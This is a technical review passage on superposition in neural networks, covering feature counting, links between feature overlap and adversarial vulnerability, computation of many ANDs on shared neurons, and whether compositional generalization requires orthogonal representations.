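Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023) that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) traces this effect, called incidental polysemanticity, to the random initial weights, which can place a neuron close to several concepts at once. Regularization, which penalizes large weights, can also contribute. So although trained networks mix features almost everywhere, as defenders might also point out, this does not by itself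 show that mixing is useful.

We can estimate how often this could happen. Suppose that each of 100 features starts with its largest weight on a randomly chosen neuron out of 1,000, and that training strengthens whichever weight is already largest. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting on the same neuron, so we should expect about five pairs to share a neuron even though at least 900 neurons have no feature. With only 100 neurons, we should expect about 50 pairs.

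The shared neurons in this example differ from the polysemantic neurons produced by rotating two features, because here the features' directions overlap. But the layer has enough dimensions to keep the features separate, and the overlap doesn't help the network. Accidental overlap like this cannot explain a layer with more features than dimensions, where some overlap is unavoidable. It does show that we cannot infer a need for superposition from mixed neurons alone.

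Regularization can also compress a representation that has more than enough dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained image classifiers with 384 dimensions for ten classes. As they increased weight decay from 0.1 to 2, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95 percent of the variation fell from 29 to 6, which is too few for ten class directions to be orthogonal.

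To separate mixing from packing, researchers have to estimate how many features a layer holds. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They train a sparse autoencoder on the layer and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

the exponential of the entropy, a measure of how evenly the activation is distributed. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues consider a layer to be in superposition when F exceeds its number of neurons m. In toy models, where they could check the count against the weights, the correlation was 0.94. In other networks F depends on the autoencoder's settings, so they recommend it for comparing networks and not as an absolute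 count.

Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, shows why the distinction matters. It makes neurons more polysemantic, because a network must spread each feature over several neurons to preserve it when some are switched off. Yet Bereska and colleagues found that in small networks dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half.

They also found tasks on which networks did not use superposition. Small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences had about 12 and 10 effective features, respectively. When the researchers compressed the layers below those sizes, the number of effective features fell with the width, and performance eventually collapsed. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features on most inputs, and the capacity argument also implies that sharing dimensions does not help in that case.

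In another experiment, a network learned addition modulo 53, in which sums wrap around after 52 as hours do on a clock. It first memorized the training examples and only later began to answer new ones correctly. The effective number of features dropped sharply at that point, so the network used fewer features to generalize than to memorize. A network can replace memorized sums with a compact rule, but there may be no such rule for facts about people and places.

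### Adversarial attacks as a price of overlap

Superposition may also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, a weakness that average loss does not measure. An adversarial example is an input with a change too small to matter to a person that makes a network give a wrong answer. Interference stays small on ordinary inputs because the errors from different features tend to cancel, but an attacker can choose changes whose errors all add up.

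An attacker who can nudge every feature up or down can shift one feature's readout further when the features are in superposition. If a network spreads d features evenly over m dimensions, using directions of length one, a feature's squared dot products with all the directions, including its own, add up to d/m. A nudge of a given total size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) can then move the readout √(d/m) times as far as it could if each feature had its own dimension. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the factor is 15.6. An attacker could push an absent feature's readout from 0 to 0.5 by changing that feature by only 0.002 and every other feature by about 0.00003. Attackers of real networks have less freedom, because they control pixels or words and cannot set features independently.

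Elhage and colleagues found this effect in their toy models. As features became sparser and superposition appeared, vulnerability to attack more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability has the same cause, since there are good explanations that do not involve superposition.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and again found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition. It dipped where features formed opposite pairs, which suggests that the arrangement of the feature directions matters as well as their number. They then trained new models on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. At the same feature sparsity, these models represented fewer features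 per dimension than the ordinary models. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about half that of the ordinary model.

Their evidence from a larger network is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and found that the activations of adversarially trained versions were easier to reconstruct with the same number of active latents. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But adversarial training could make activations simpler in some other way. They also point out that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness.

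### When the width equals the number of classes

Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlap more directly in an artificial task. Each of d classes has its own group of inputs, and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. The network compresses the inputs into m dimensions and then calculates a score for each class. Because the researchers could compute the correct answer for any input, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

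If wᵢ is the direction of class i, the small change that most effectively turns an answer of class i into class j alters each input of class c in proportion to w_c · (wⱼ − wᵢ). This is zero for every class except i and j when the directions are orthogonal, but when they overlap, the attack can also use inputs that belong to unrelated classes. The changes found by a standard search for attacks closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match).

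Once m equalled d, the class directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. At a fixed width of two, the network's accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 percent with two classes to 11.1 percent with eight. Overlap also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another. When the data led separately trained networks to arrange their classes in the same way, 98 percent of attacks transferred, compared with 5 percent when the arrangements varied freely.

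However, the task is unusually favorable to this explanation. A network with enough dimensions can calculate the correct answer exactly, so an attacker can change its answer only by changing the correct answer too. Interference is therefore almost the only weakness an attacker can exploit in this task.

In image classifiers, by contrast, widening the layer did not make attacks less damaging. Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer just before its final scores. At a width of 2, attacks reduced accuracy from 57.6 to 11.5 percent. At a width of 10, which has room for ten orthogonal directions, they reduced it from 89.1 to 13.8 percent. The attacks therefore removed 80 percent of the original accuracy at the smaller width and 85 percent at the larger.

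The overlaps did affect the attacks. At a width of 2, an attack's effects on the other classes had a correlation of 0.89 with the overlaps between class directions. At a width of 10 the correlation was only 0.16, although the attacks still worked. They may have relied on superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not change, or on something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

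### Robust training can add features

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should consistently reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction with their entropy-based count on networks of different sizes and image tasks of different difficulty.

When networks had to distinguish only two classes, adversarial training raised the effective number of features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, the number usually fell, by up to 60 percent. Whether networks gained or lost features also depended on their size. Networks with one hidden layer of eight neurons lost features even on easy tasks, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes.

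In ResNet-18, the same design that Gorton and Lewis studied, early layers lost up to half of their effective features and late layers gained up to four times as many. The late-layer gains disappeared when the researchers reduced the network to a quarter of its usual width.

These results contradict the simple prediction, but they don't rule out interference as a cause of vulnerability. F estimates how many features a layer uses, not how much their directions overlap. If adversarial training raised F from 100 to 200 in a layer of 512 neurons, the features could still have directions that don't overlap. Adversarial training did reduce the number of features where neurons were scarce, as Gorton and Lewis would expect.

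Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity become more robust by adding features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it have to drop features. Robustness without a loss of ability might then require extra capacity, which would be a reason to build wider networks even if interference doesn't make them vulnerable.

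## Whether sharing still pays when a network must compute

Most of the evidence so far concerns layers that store features and pass them on. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, for example "a question about French history" from "a question", "France" and "history". Doing this with shared neurons is harder than storing features. A later readout can remove the interference if a layer only stores features, but when the layer computes, the interference enters the neurons together with the features, and the ReLU acts on the sum of both. The weights also have to specify which inputs each new feature depends on, and this information takes up space in the weights even if the new features share neurons.

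### Absolute values on shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues showed that a small trained network can perform computation in superposition, which means computing more new features than it has neurons. Its inputs are usually zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1, and it must output the absolute value of each:

y = ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x) + b).

A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so without sharing neurons it needs two for each feature. With three features and six neurons, training found this solution. The researchers then gave a network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing, and made each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. When features were active 30 percent of the time, each neuron served a single feature. At 3 percent, a few neurons each served many unimportant features, and at 0.1 percent every neuron served many features.

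The weights of one such network show how it limits interference. Suppose a neuron takes 2x₁ − ½x₂ as input and contributes to the first output with weight ½ and to the second with weight 2. When x₁ = 1, the first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4. When x₂ = −1, the second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives only 0.25. Nearly all the interference therefore affects the second output. Another neuron pushes that output far below zero whenever x₁ is positive, and the final ReLU changes the negative value to zero, which is the correct answer.

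Each output in this task depends on a single input, so the network never has to combine features.

### Half a million ANDs on ten thousand neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a task that requires a layer to combine its inputs. Each of d inputs is either on (1) or off (0), with at most k on at once. A linear readout from the layer must be able to recover the AND of every pair of inputs, which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise.

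The obvious design gives each pair of inputs its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With a thousand inputs, this takes 499,500 neurons, one for each pair. In the shared design, each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its inputs are on. The readout for a pair averages all the neurons that connect to both inputs.

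Suppose each neuron connects to each input with probability p. If both inputs in a pair are on, every neuron in the average has an activation of at least 1. If only one is on, a neuron activates only if it also connects to another active input, and the average is about (k − 1)p. If neither is on, a neuron must connect to two other active inputs, and the average is about k(k − 1)p²/2. A small p keeps these errors low, but it also reduces the expected number of neurons the pair shares, mp², which must be large enough for chance variations to cancel.

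With 10,000 neurons, p = 0.05 and three active inputs, a pair of inputs has about 25 neurons in common. Its readout averages 1.05 when both inputs are on, 0.1 when one is on and 0.007 when neither is. The layer computes an AND for each of half a million pairs, or about 50 per neuron. But these readout values are averages, and with so many pairs some readouts will be wrong on some inputs.

Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed k, a width of order log⁸ d/ε² is enough to keep the error below ε for every pair and every allowed input. This width grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but the eighth power makes it very large at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ d is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs, using logarithms to base 2. A dedicated design, with one neuron per pair, would need 5 × 10¹¹ neurons. If the constant in front of the formula is 1, the shared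 design needs a fifth as many neurons as the dedicated design at ε = 0.5, the largest error that a threshold could correct, and five times as many at ε = 0.1.

If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the sufficient width rises to order √d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, because the layer reads its inputs with some error. In a deep network, that error would grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by alternating layers that compute with layers that reduce the error in the activations. They sketch a proof that a network of width m can then emulate a logical circuit of width about m^1.5.

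Sharing reduces the number of neurons in these designs but not the number of weights. The example with 10,000 neurons uses about 500,000 weights for input connections and another 12.5 million to read every pair, at 25 weights per pair. A design with one neuron per pair uses only 1.5 million weights, because each neuron needs just two input connections and one output connection.

### A limit from counting

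A network usually needs the ANDs of only particular pairs of its features, and its weights have to specify which pairs. Adler and Shavit used this observation to derive a limit on computation in superposition. They considered a single architecture that can compute any list of D ANDs, in any order, given suitable parameters.

The proof counts the orders in which the same D ANDs can appear at the outputs. There are D! orders, and each gives a different function, so each needs different parameters. Parameters that take up B bits have at most 2ᴮ settings, so B must be at least log₂ D!, which grows as D log D. For example, three ANDs have six orders, so they need at least three bits.

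A network with a fixed number of layers, m × m weights per layer, and a fixed number of bits per weight has on the order of m² bits in total. To compute D features, its width must therefore be at least of order √(D log D). Equivalently, a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features, whereas the number it can store grows exponentially with m.

For m = 4,096, m²/log₂ m is about 1.4 million, but the constants matter. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has enough bits to specify an ordering of about 0.9 million features at one bit per weight, or about 12 million at 16 bits per weight.

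Allowing errors doesn't change the order of the limit. Adler and Shavit tested the network on D inputs, each of which makes exactly one AND true, and allowed it to be wrong on any fixed share of them below one half. They needed such inputs because on most inputs with two active features, every AND on a short list is false, so a network that always answered "false" would usually be right.

The limit applies to an architecture that can compute every list, not to any single function. The all-pairs network can be narrower than the limit seems to allow because its list of ANDs never changes. The limit also assumes that the ANDs must appear in a particular order. If they may appear in any order, the proof gives only D bits instead of D log D, as long as the list contains at most half of all pairs.

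A trained language model computes one function, so the theorem does not directly cover it. Adler and Shavit suggest that a similar argument might apply to the untrained architecture if training it on differently shuffled texts produced sufficiently different functions, but they have not proved that it would. Much of what a language model learns, such as who wrote which book, looks more like an arbitrary list than a fixed rule, so a limit of this kind probably applies to language models, though nobody knows the constants.

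Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to their limit. It assigns each AND a small random group of neurons, sends both inputs to that group, and uses a bias of −1 so that the group responds only when both inputs are on. The groups overlap, and later steps remove the resulting noise. Inputs that take part in many ANDs need a different method, closer to the one used by Hänni and colleagues.

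The construction has a width of order √D · log D. (The paper's abstract puts the logarithm inside the square root, but the body puts it outside, and only the body's version is consistent with the parameter count of order D log² D.) Ignoring constants, a width of 4,096 is enough for 65,536 ANDs, because √65,536 × log₂ 65,536 = 256 × 16 = 4,096.

The network is always correct as long as at most two inputs are active. Handling k active inputs multiplies the width by a further factor of order k2ᵏ log d, and k2ᵏ alone is about 21 million at k = 20. The construction is therefore little evidence about layers with dozens of active features.

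### Neurons can be shared, parameters cannot

These results support the claim that superposition is necessary at a fixed width. A layer of m neurons could compute only m new features if each had its own neuron, but it can compute nearly m² if the features share neurons.

They don't support the claim at a fixed number of parameters. A dedicated network for the same list of ANDs has D neurons with two input connections each. Recording which two of n inputs a neuron reads takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so the whole list takes about 2D log₂ n bits. If every input takes part in some AND, this is also of order D log D. The dedicated network's description is therefore within a constant factor of the minimum the counting argument allows, so sharing neurons can't make it much shorter.

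For 65,536 ANDs, the dedicated network has 131,072 input connections. A shared layer of width 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, or 128 times as many, but only a sixteenth as many activations. In this comparison, sharing makes the layer narrower but requires more weights and more arithmetic. That agrees with the experiments in which narrow classifiers improved when researchers spread the same weights over more neurons.

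In work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel reached a similar conclusion for computation in general. They showed how to fit many small networks into one large network when only a few of the small ones are active at once. The number that fits depends on the small networks' total number of parameters rather than neurons.

Sharing could still help in practice because ordinary hardware handles wide, sparse networks poorly, but that advantage could disappear on chips designed for sparse connections.

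### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-neuron network that seemed to have learned such weights. Its task was to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse inputs, which it represented as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection added the inputs to the neurons' output, so the neurons had to compute only the ReLU part.

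Without sharing, the 50 neurons could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and none of the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this naive solution. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the network relied less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, and they gave the phenomenon a separate name, compressed computation.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the lower loss to a side effect of the design. The 100 random directions are not quite orthogonal, so each input comes back from the residual connection mixed with a little of the others. The neurons have to correct for this, and their real target is

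ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix of small numbers that describes the mixing. In 1,000 dimensions, the overlaps between random directions have a typical size of about 0.03.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network on this target and varied the mixing matrix M. With M set to zero, the network did no better than the naive solution. When they removed M from a network trained with it and continued training, the loss immediately returned to the naive level. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the typical size of the entries grew, up to about 0.03. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 dimensions most closely associated with M.

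The network apparently did better by fitting the linear mixing rather than computing 100 separate ReLUs. This explanation is incomplete, because weights that the researchers built from M alone beat the naive solution but not the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without error bars. But the advantage disappears at M = 0, which is hard to reconcile with computation in superposition, since that should not need the mixing.

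### A different loss produces a shared code

Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of both papers, then helped find a version of the task in which networks do share neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). On average, two of the 100 inputs were active. The network again found the naive solution and ignored half of the features when trained with the usual squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Every other exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

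The network learns a simple code in which each feature uses five to seven of the 50 neurons and each neuron is shared by ten to twelve features. A feature's weights are about 0.34 to its own neurons and about −0.02 to the others. The output weights roughly invert this pattern.

Two tests suggest that the network works this way. In the first, the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, and the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. In the second, they rebuilt the network from its pattern of connections and three numbers: a large input weight, a small input weight and an output scale. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for the naive solution. Randomly generated patterns did about as well as the learned one, provided the researchers first reduced the overlaps between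 features.

The pattern resembles the random connections of Hänni and colleagues, though the task uses continuous values and a single layer. The outputs are also systematically too small, because shrinking them reduces interference with the other features. When a single positive input is active, its output is about 0.81 times the correct value.

### Many small errors or a few large ones

When only one input is active and it is positive, a shared code can at best match the naive solution's squared error in this network. Each output is then proportional to the active input, so we can describe the network by a 100 × 100 table of outputs for each input. Everything passes through 50 neurons and the output step is linear, so the table has rank at most 50. The ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and any table of rank at most 50 differs from it by a total squared error of at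 least 50, or 0.5 per feature. The naive solution reaches this minimum, with an error of 0 on half of the features and 1 on the rest.

The code that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found does worse by this measure. If it spreads interference evenly over the outputs, an output slope of 0.81 implies a total squared error of about 0.69 per feature. It does better under the fourth-power loss because that loss gives small errors very little weight. A hundred errors of 0.1 are as bad as one error of 1 under squared error, but only a hundredth as bad under the fourth power.

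The absolute-value network learned to share neurons under ordinary squared error, but it has a ReLU after its outputs, which can remove interference entirely. Sharing therefore helps when small errors have little effect, either because the loss barely penalizes them or because a later nonlinear step reduces them. Language models have nonlinear neurons in every block, so they may well be closer to the absolute-value network, but nobody has tested this directly.

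Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same effect of the loss in a separate set of 400 small networks with widths of up to 400. After training with squared error, even the best linear readout picked up 19 to 32 times the minimum possible interference, and at least one feature was undetectable in the worst case, however few were active. After training with the fourth power of the error, interference was within 0.02 percent of the minimum. The number of active features at which detection was certain to fail for at least one feature rose with width, from about 4.5 to 10.5. An untrained random code did almost as well, and the advantage of training over it shrank from 42 to 18 percent as the networks became wider.

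### Sharing with a neuron to spare for every pair

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs task, usually with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons to compute the 4,950 ANDs. The networks learned to share neurons, but differently from how Hänni and colleagues had proposed. Every neuron responded to every input with one of two weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

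For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups. The table gives a typical activation for each group, assuming a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs.

| Inputs on | A: both weights positive | B₁: only the first positive | B₂: only the second positive | C: both negative | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
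| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. Other active inputs add noise, but each group contains many neurons, so most of the noise averages out. Newgas estimates that the variance of the remaining error is of order k²/m. For the sparse design, the variance is closer to k/√m, so the dense circuit is more accurate as long as few inputs are active. This estimate is approximate, and Newgas found that with ten or more active inputs, narrow networks often used cruder solutions instead.

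Training used squared error here, but Newgas gave extra weight to the rare cases in which one or both inputs of a pair were on. Small errors on the many inactive pairs therefore added little to the loss, much as they do when errors are raised to the fourth power.

The networks shared neurons even when they had 4,950, enough to give each AND its own. Newgas points to weight decay, which favors many small weights over a few large ones, and to the benefit of averaging over more neurons. As with incidental polysemanticity, a shortage of neurons did not cause the sharing.

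Other small networks have learned shared codes. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained one to produce probability distributions over a few tokens from a large vocabulary. It seems to represent each token by a small set of neurons and to combine the sets for all the tokens it needs. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for recording which items belong to a set, works the same way and occasionally reports an item that isn't in the set. In *Computation in superposition*, researchers designed a shared mechanism for recognizing valid pairs of first and last names, and found that a trained network used it only in part. Training can therefore produce shared computation in toy tasks, but its form varies with the task and the loss.

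### Readable does not mean used

Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, which produced a similar pattern of output weights. Hänni and colleagues had proved a general version of this result. A linear readout from an untrained layer with random weights can recover the AND of any pair to within ε, once the layer's width is of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

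Their readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights from the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs. If the weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution and no other inputs are active, the same-sign neurons have an average activation of 0.80 when both inputs are on, and the opposite-sign neurons average 0.33. When only one input is on, both groups average 0.40, so the difference disappears. The readout therefore responds only to the combination, although nothing in the network was designed to compute it.

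Counting features with probes is therefore risky. A random layer with a thousand inputs, if it is wide enough, contains about half a million readable ANDs of two inputs, possibly many more than it has neurons. If superposition is defined only by overlapping directions and recovery, those ANDs are in superposition, even though the layer has learned none of them and no later layer uses them. Hänni and colleagues suggest this may explain why Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, could read arbitrary exclusive-or combinations of concepts from language models. They also warn that sparse autoencoders may pick up features the model never uses.

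To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change it in the activations and check that the model's behavior changes as expected. Anthropic did this for selected latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, but nobody has done it for more features than a layer has dimensions.

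## Whether unseen combinations call for overlapping or orthogonal codes

Photographs often show cats on people but rarely people on cats. A model trained on the common kind should still recognize both the person and the cat in the rare kind. Researchers call this ability to recognize familiar parts in new combinations compositional generalization. A capable model needs this ability because training data cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

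In the earlier example of coloured shapes, any code that adds a colour pattern to a shape pattern could generalize to an unseen object, however much the patterns overlapped. That conclusion depends on the readout fitting its training examples exactly. Readouts trained in the usual way only have to put examples on the correct side of a boundary, and overlap matters more for them.

### A theorem in favor of orthogonal codes

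Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what structure a model's embeddings of pictures must have if the model generalizes perfectly to new combinations of concept values. Each picture has one value for each of several concepts, such as animal, size and background, and a separate linear readout has to identify the value of each concept. The readouts don't have to identify how the parts of a picture relate, such as which animal is on top of another.

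The theorem rests on three requirements. Divisibility means that for every combination of values, the embedding space contains points that the readouts would classify as that combination. Transferability means that readouts trained on any permitted subset of the combinations classify every combination correctly. Stability means that readouts trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities, not just the same answers, for every picture.

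The proof covers concepts with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on a standard classification loss. Let c be the number of concepts. (The paper calls it k, but this report uses k for the number of features active at once.) The training set can contain any 2^(c−1) + 1 of the 2ᶜ combinations, which is just over half, or one combination and the c others that differ from it in a single concept. For ten concepts, the second option requires only 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

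If all three requirements hold, every embedding is a sum of parts, one for each concept, and switching one concept changes the embedding in a direction orthogonal to the change from switching any other. Conversely, embeddings with this structure meet all three requirements.

The proof is easiest to follow with the small training sets. When a boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which lies halfway between the closest points of the two classes. We can scale the readout so that these closest points score 1 and −1. In a small training set, only one picture differs from the rest in a given concept, so it must be one of the closest points. Every combination is the odd one out in some permitted training set, and stability requires the readout to be the same for all of these sets. Every combination must therefore score exactly 1 or −1,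 whatever its other concepts are.

The readout's weights point along the shortest line between the odd picture and the others. Uselis and colleagues compare two neighboring training sets to show that this line joins two pictures that differ only in the concept being read. If it didn't, moving along the line would also change another concept's score, and that same change would have to be positive for one training set and negative for the other, which is impossible. Switching a concept therefore always shifts the embedding by the same vector, which points along that concept's weights. Switching any other concept leaves the first concept's score unchanged, so its shift must be orthogonal to those weights.

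### Correct answers from overlapping directions

A small example shows which requirement rules out overlap. Suppose "person" and "cat" are directions of length one with a dot product of 0.3, and a picture's embedding is the sum of the directions for the things it contains. The table gives the scores of two readouts for "person", each trained on three of the four possible pictures.

| Picture | Trained without "both" | Trained without "cat only" |
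|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | −1 |
| Person only | 1 | 1 |
| Cat only | −1 | −0.4 |
| Both | 1 | 1.6 |

Both readouts classify all four pictures correctly, including the one missing from their training. They violate stability only because their scores differ. The readout trained without "cat only" would give a wrong answer if the dot product were above 0.5. In this example, the readouts can answer correctly when the directions overlap moderately, but exact stability requires orthogonal directions.

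Uselis and colleagues say that stability may hold only approximately in practice. Without it, a boundary could pass arbitrarily close to some pictures, and retraining could change their classification. They also show that correct answers alone don't require embeddings to be sums of parts. In one constructed example, linear readouts are perfectly accurate although sums of parts account for only 32 percent of the variation.

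Small overlaps can add up when many features are active, but they don't necessarily do much harm. In the earlier example of a million features in 4,096 dimensions, with 20 active, the typical interference was 0.07. If a readout points along its feature's own direction, that interference would shift its score by about 0.14, and it would take a shift of 1 to change the answer.

### Three features in a plane

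The theorem's companion result concerns width. Uselis and colleagues prove that linear readouts need at least c dimensions to classify every combination of c concepts, however many values each concept has. With two values per concept, each readout divides the space with one flat boundary. In m dimensions, c boundaries create at most

C(c, 0) + C(c, 1) + … + C(c, m)

regions, where C(c, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from c. If m is less than c, this is fewer than the 2ᶜ regions needed. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts have eight combinations.

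This seems to rule out superposition, since a layer could have no more yes-or-no features than dimensions. But the bound assumes that every combination can occur, including one with all the features active. If at most k of d features are active, the number of combinations is only C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, k), and the same counting argument requires only k dimensions. (That is a weak minimum, and the limits proved by Garg and colleagues are higher.)

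The red, green and blue arrows from the beginning, 120 degrees apart in a plane, illustrate the difference. If at most two colours are present, each at full strength, there are seven combinations for the seven regions. The value along a colour's own arrow is 1 when that colour is alone, 0.5 when one other is present, and 0 or less when the colour is absent. A threshold of 0.25 therefore classifies all seven combinations correctly, although the three features overlap in two dimensions.

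Training may not find that threshold, however. Suppose the training set contains every allowed combination except red with green. The widest-margin readout for red then gives green a negative weight and scores the unseen combination −1, the same as a picture with no colours. If the three colours had orthogonal directions in three dimensions, the same training set would produce a readout that correctly scores the combination 1. The overlap therefore causes the error here, even though a suitable linear readout exists.

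### Values that exclude one another

The theorem requires orthogonality between different concepts, but values of the same concept may overlap, so a code can meet this condition and still use superposition. The systematic dense code for coloured shapes, which represents eight features in four dimensions, does both. Two of its units encode only colour and the other two encode only shape, so a change in colour is always orthogonal to a change in shape.

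This code reconciles orthogonality with sparsity because an object has only one colour and one shape at a time. Colours never have to appear together, so they can share dimensions, while colour and shape vary freely and need separate ones. (The formal proof covers only two values per concept. For concepts with more values, Uselis and colleagues extend the condition by analogy.)

Overlapping codes can use far fewer dimensions than there are values. Three concepts with twelve values each have 36 values and 1,728 combinations, but three dimensions are enough if the correct value only has to score highest. If each value's readout must instead give one fixed score to every picture with that value and another to every picture without it, Uselis and colleagues prove that a model needs at least 1 + c(n − 1) dimensions. Here c is the number of concepts and n is the number of values per concept, so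 the minimum is 34 dimensions, almost one per value. The amount of packing therefore depends on how much the scores are allowed to vary.

Features of language often lie between these cases. Marine biology and abstract algebra rarely appear together, but someone could ask about both. Their features can share dimensions while reducing average performance only slightly, but a capable model should handle unseen combinations like this one.

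### What image models do

Uselis and colleagues measured how closely existing models match the predicted structure. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, two families of models that learn from captioned pictures, and DINO, a family that learns from pictures alone. Their three main image collections contained every combination of the chosen concepts. One of them, dSprites, shows simple shapes that vary in colour, size, orientation and position, and the version they used has 180,000 combinations.

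They estimated what a value such as "red" contributes to an embedding by averaging the embeddings of all red pictures. They then checked how well sums of these contributions reproduced the embeddings, after removing directions that the readouts didn't use and rescaling the rest so that a few strong directions could not dominate the result.

| Measurement | Trained models | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
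| Share of variation explained by sums of parts | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 (random) |
| Average similarity between directions of different concepts | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 (untrained encoder) |

The trained models therefore had partly additive embeddings, with nearly orthogonal directions for different concepts. To test generalization, the researchers trained readouts on 10 percent of the combinations and tested them on unseen combinations. In all three collections, models with more additive embeddings tended to be more accurate on these.

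This correlation fits the theorem, but something else, such as better training data, could improve both measurements. The tests also provide little evidence about packing, because each collection has only four to seven concepts, with at most 138 values in total, while even the narrowest models have 384 dimensions. A model could give every value its own orthogonal direction and still have most of its dimensions left. Near-orthogonality among these concepts is therefore compatible with heavy superposition among the many other features the models may represent.

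### Predicting errors from angles

If overlap harms composition, models should fail most often on combinations of features whose directions are close together. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this prediction in language models. For a set S of relevant directions a₁, a₂ and so on, they define compositional interference as

max over i of (1/|S|) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

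where |S| is the number of directions and the sum runs over every j other than i. The measure takes the direction that overlaps most with the others and divides its total overlap by the number of directions.

They began with SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump left twice" that a network must translate into actions. They trained small transformers with widths from 8 to 64 on between 4 and 80 percent of the distinct commands. Networks with overall accuracy between 20 and 99 percent were more likely to fail on commands with more interference. Differences in command length and training frequency did not explain the result.

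Lu and colleagues then tested existing models on two-step questions. To give the birth year of the author of *1984*, a model has to identify George Orwell and recall when he was born. They kept only questions whose parts the model could answer separately. To measure interference, they recorded the model's activations for each part, subtracted the average for similar prompts, and measured the angle between the results. They could then predict errors without running the combined question. When they grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between a group's interference and Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was −0.855. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed similarly strong relationships.

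Lu and colleagues also tested the models in other languages on facts they could recall in English. Interference between the directions for the fact and those for the language predicted errors better than the baseline, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. They suggest that this model's bilingual training may let it represent facts directly in Chinese, so it wouldn't need to combine an English-based representation of the fact with a separate one for the language.

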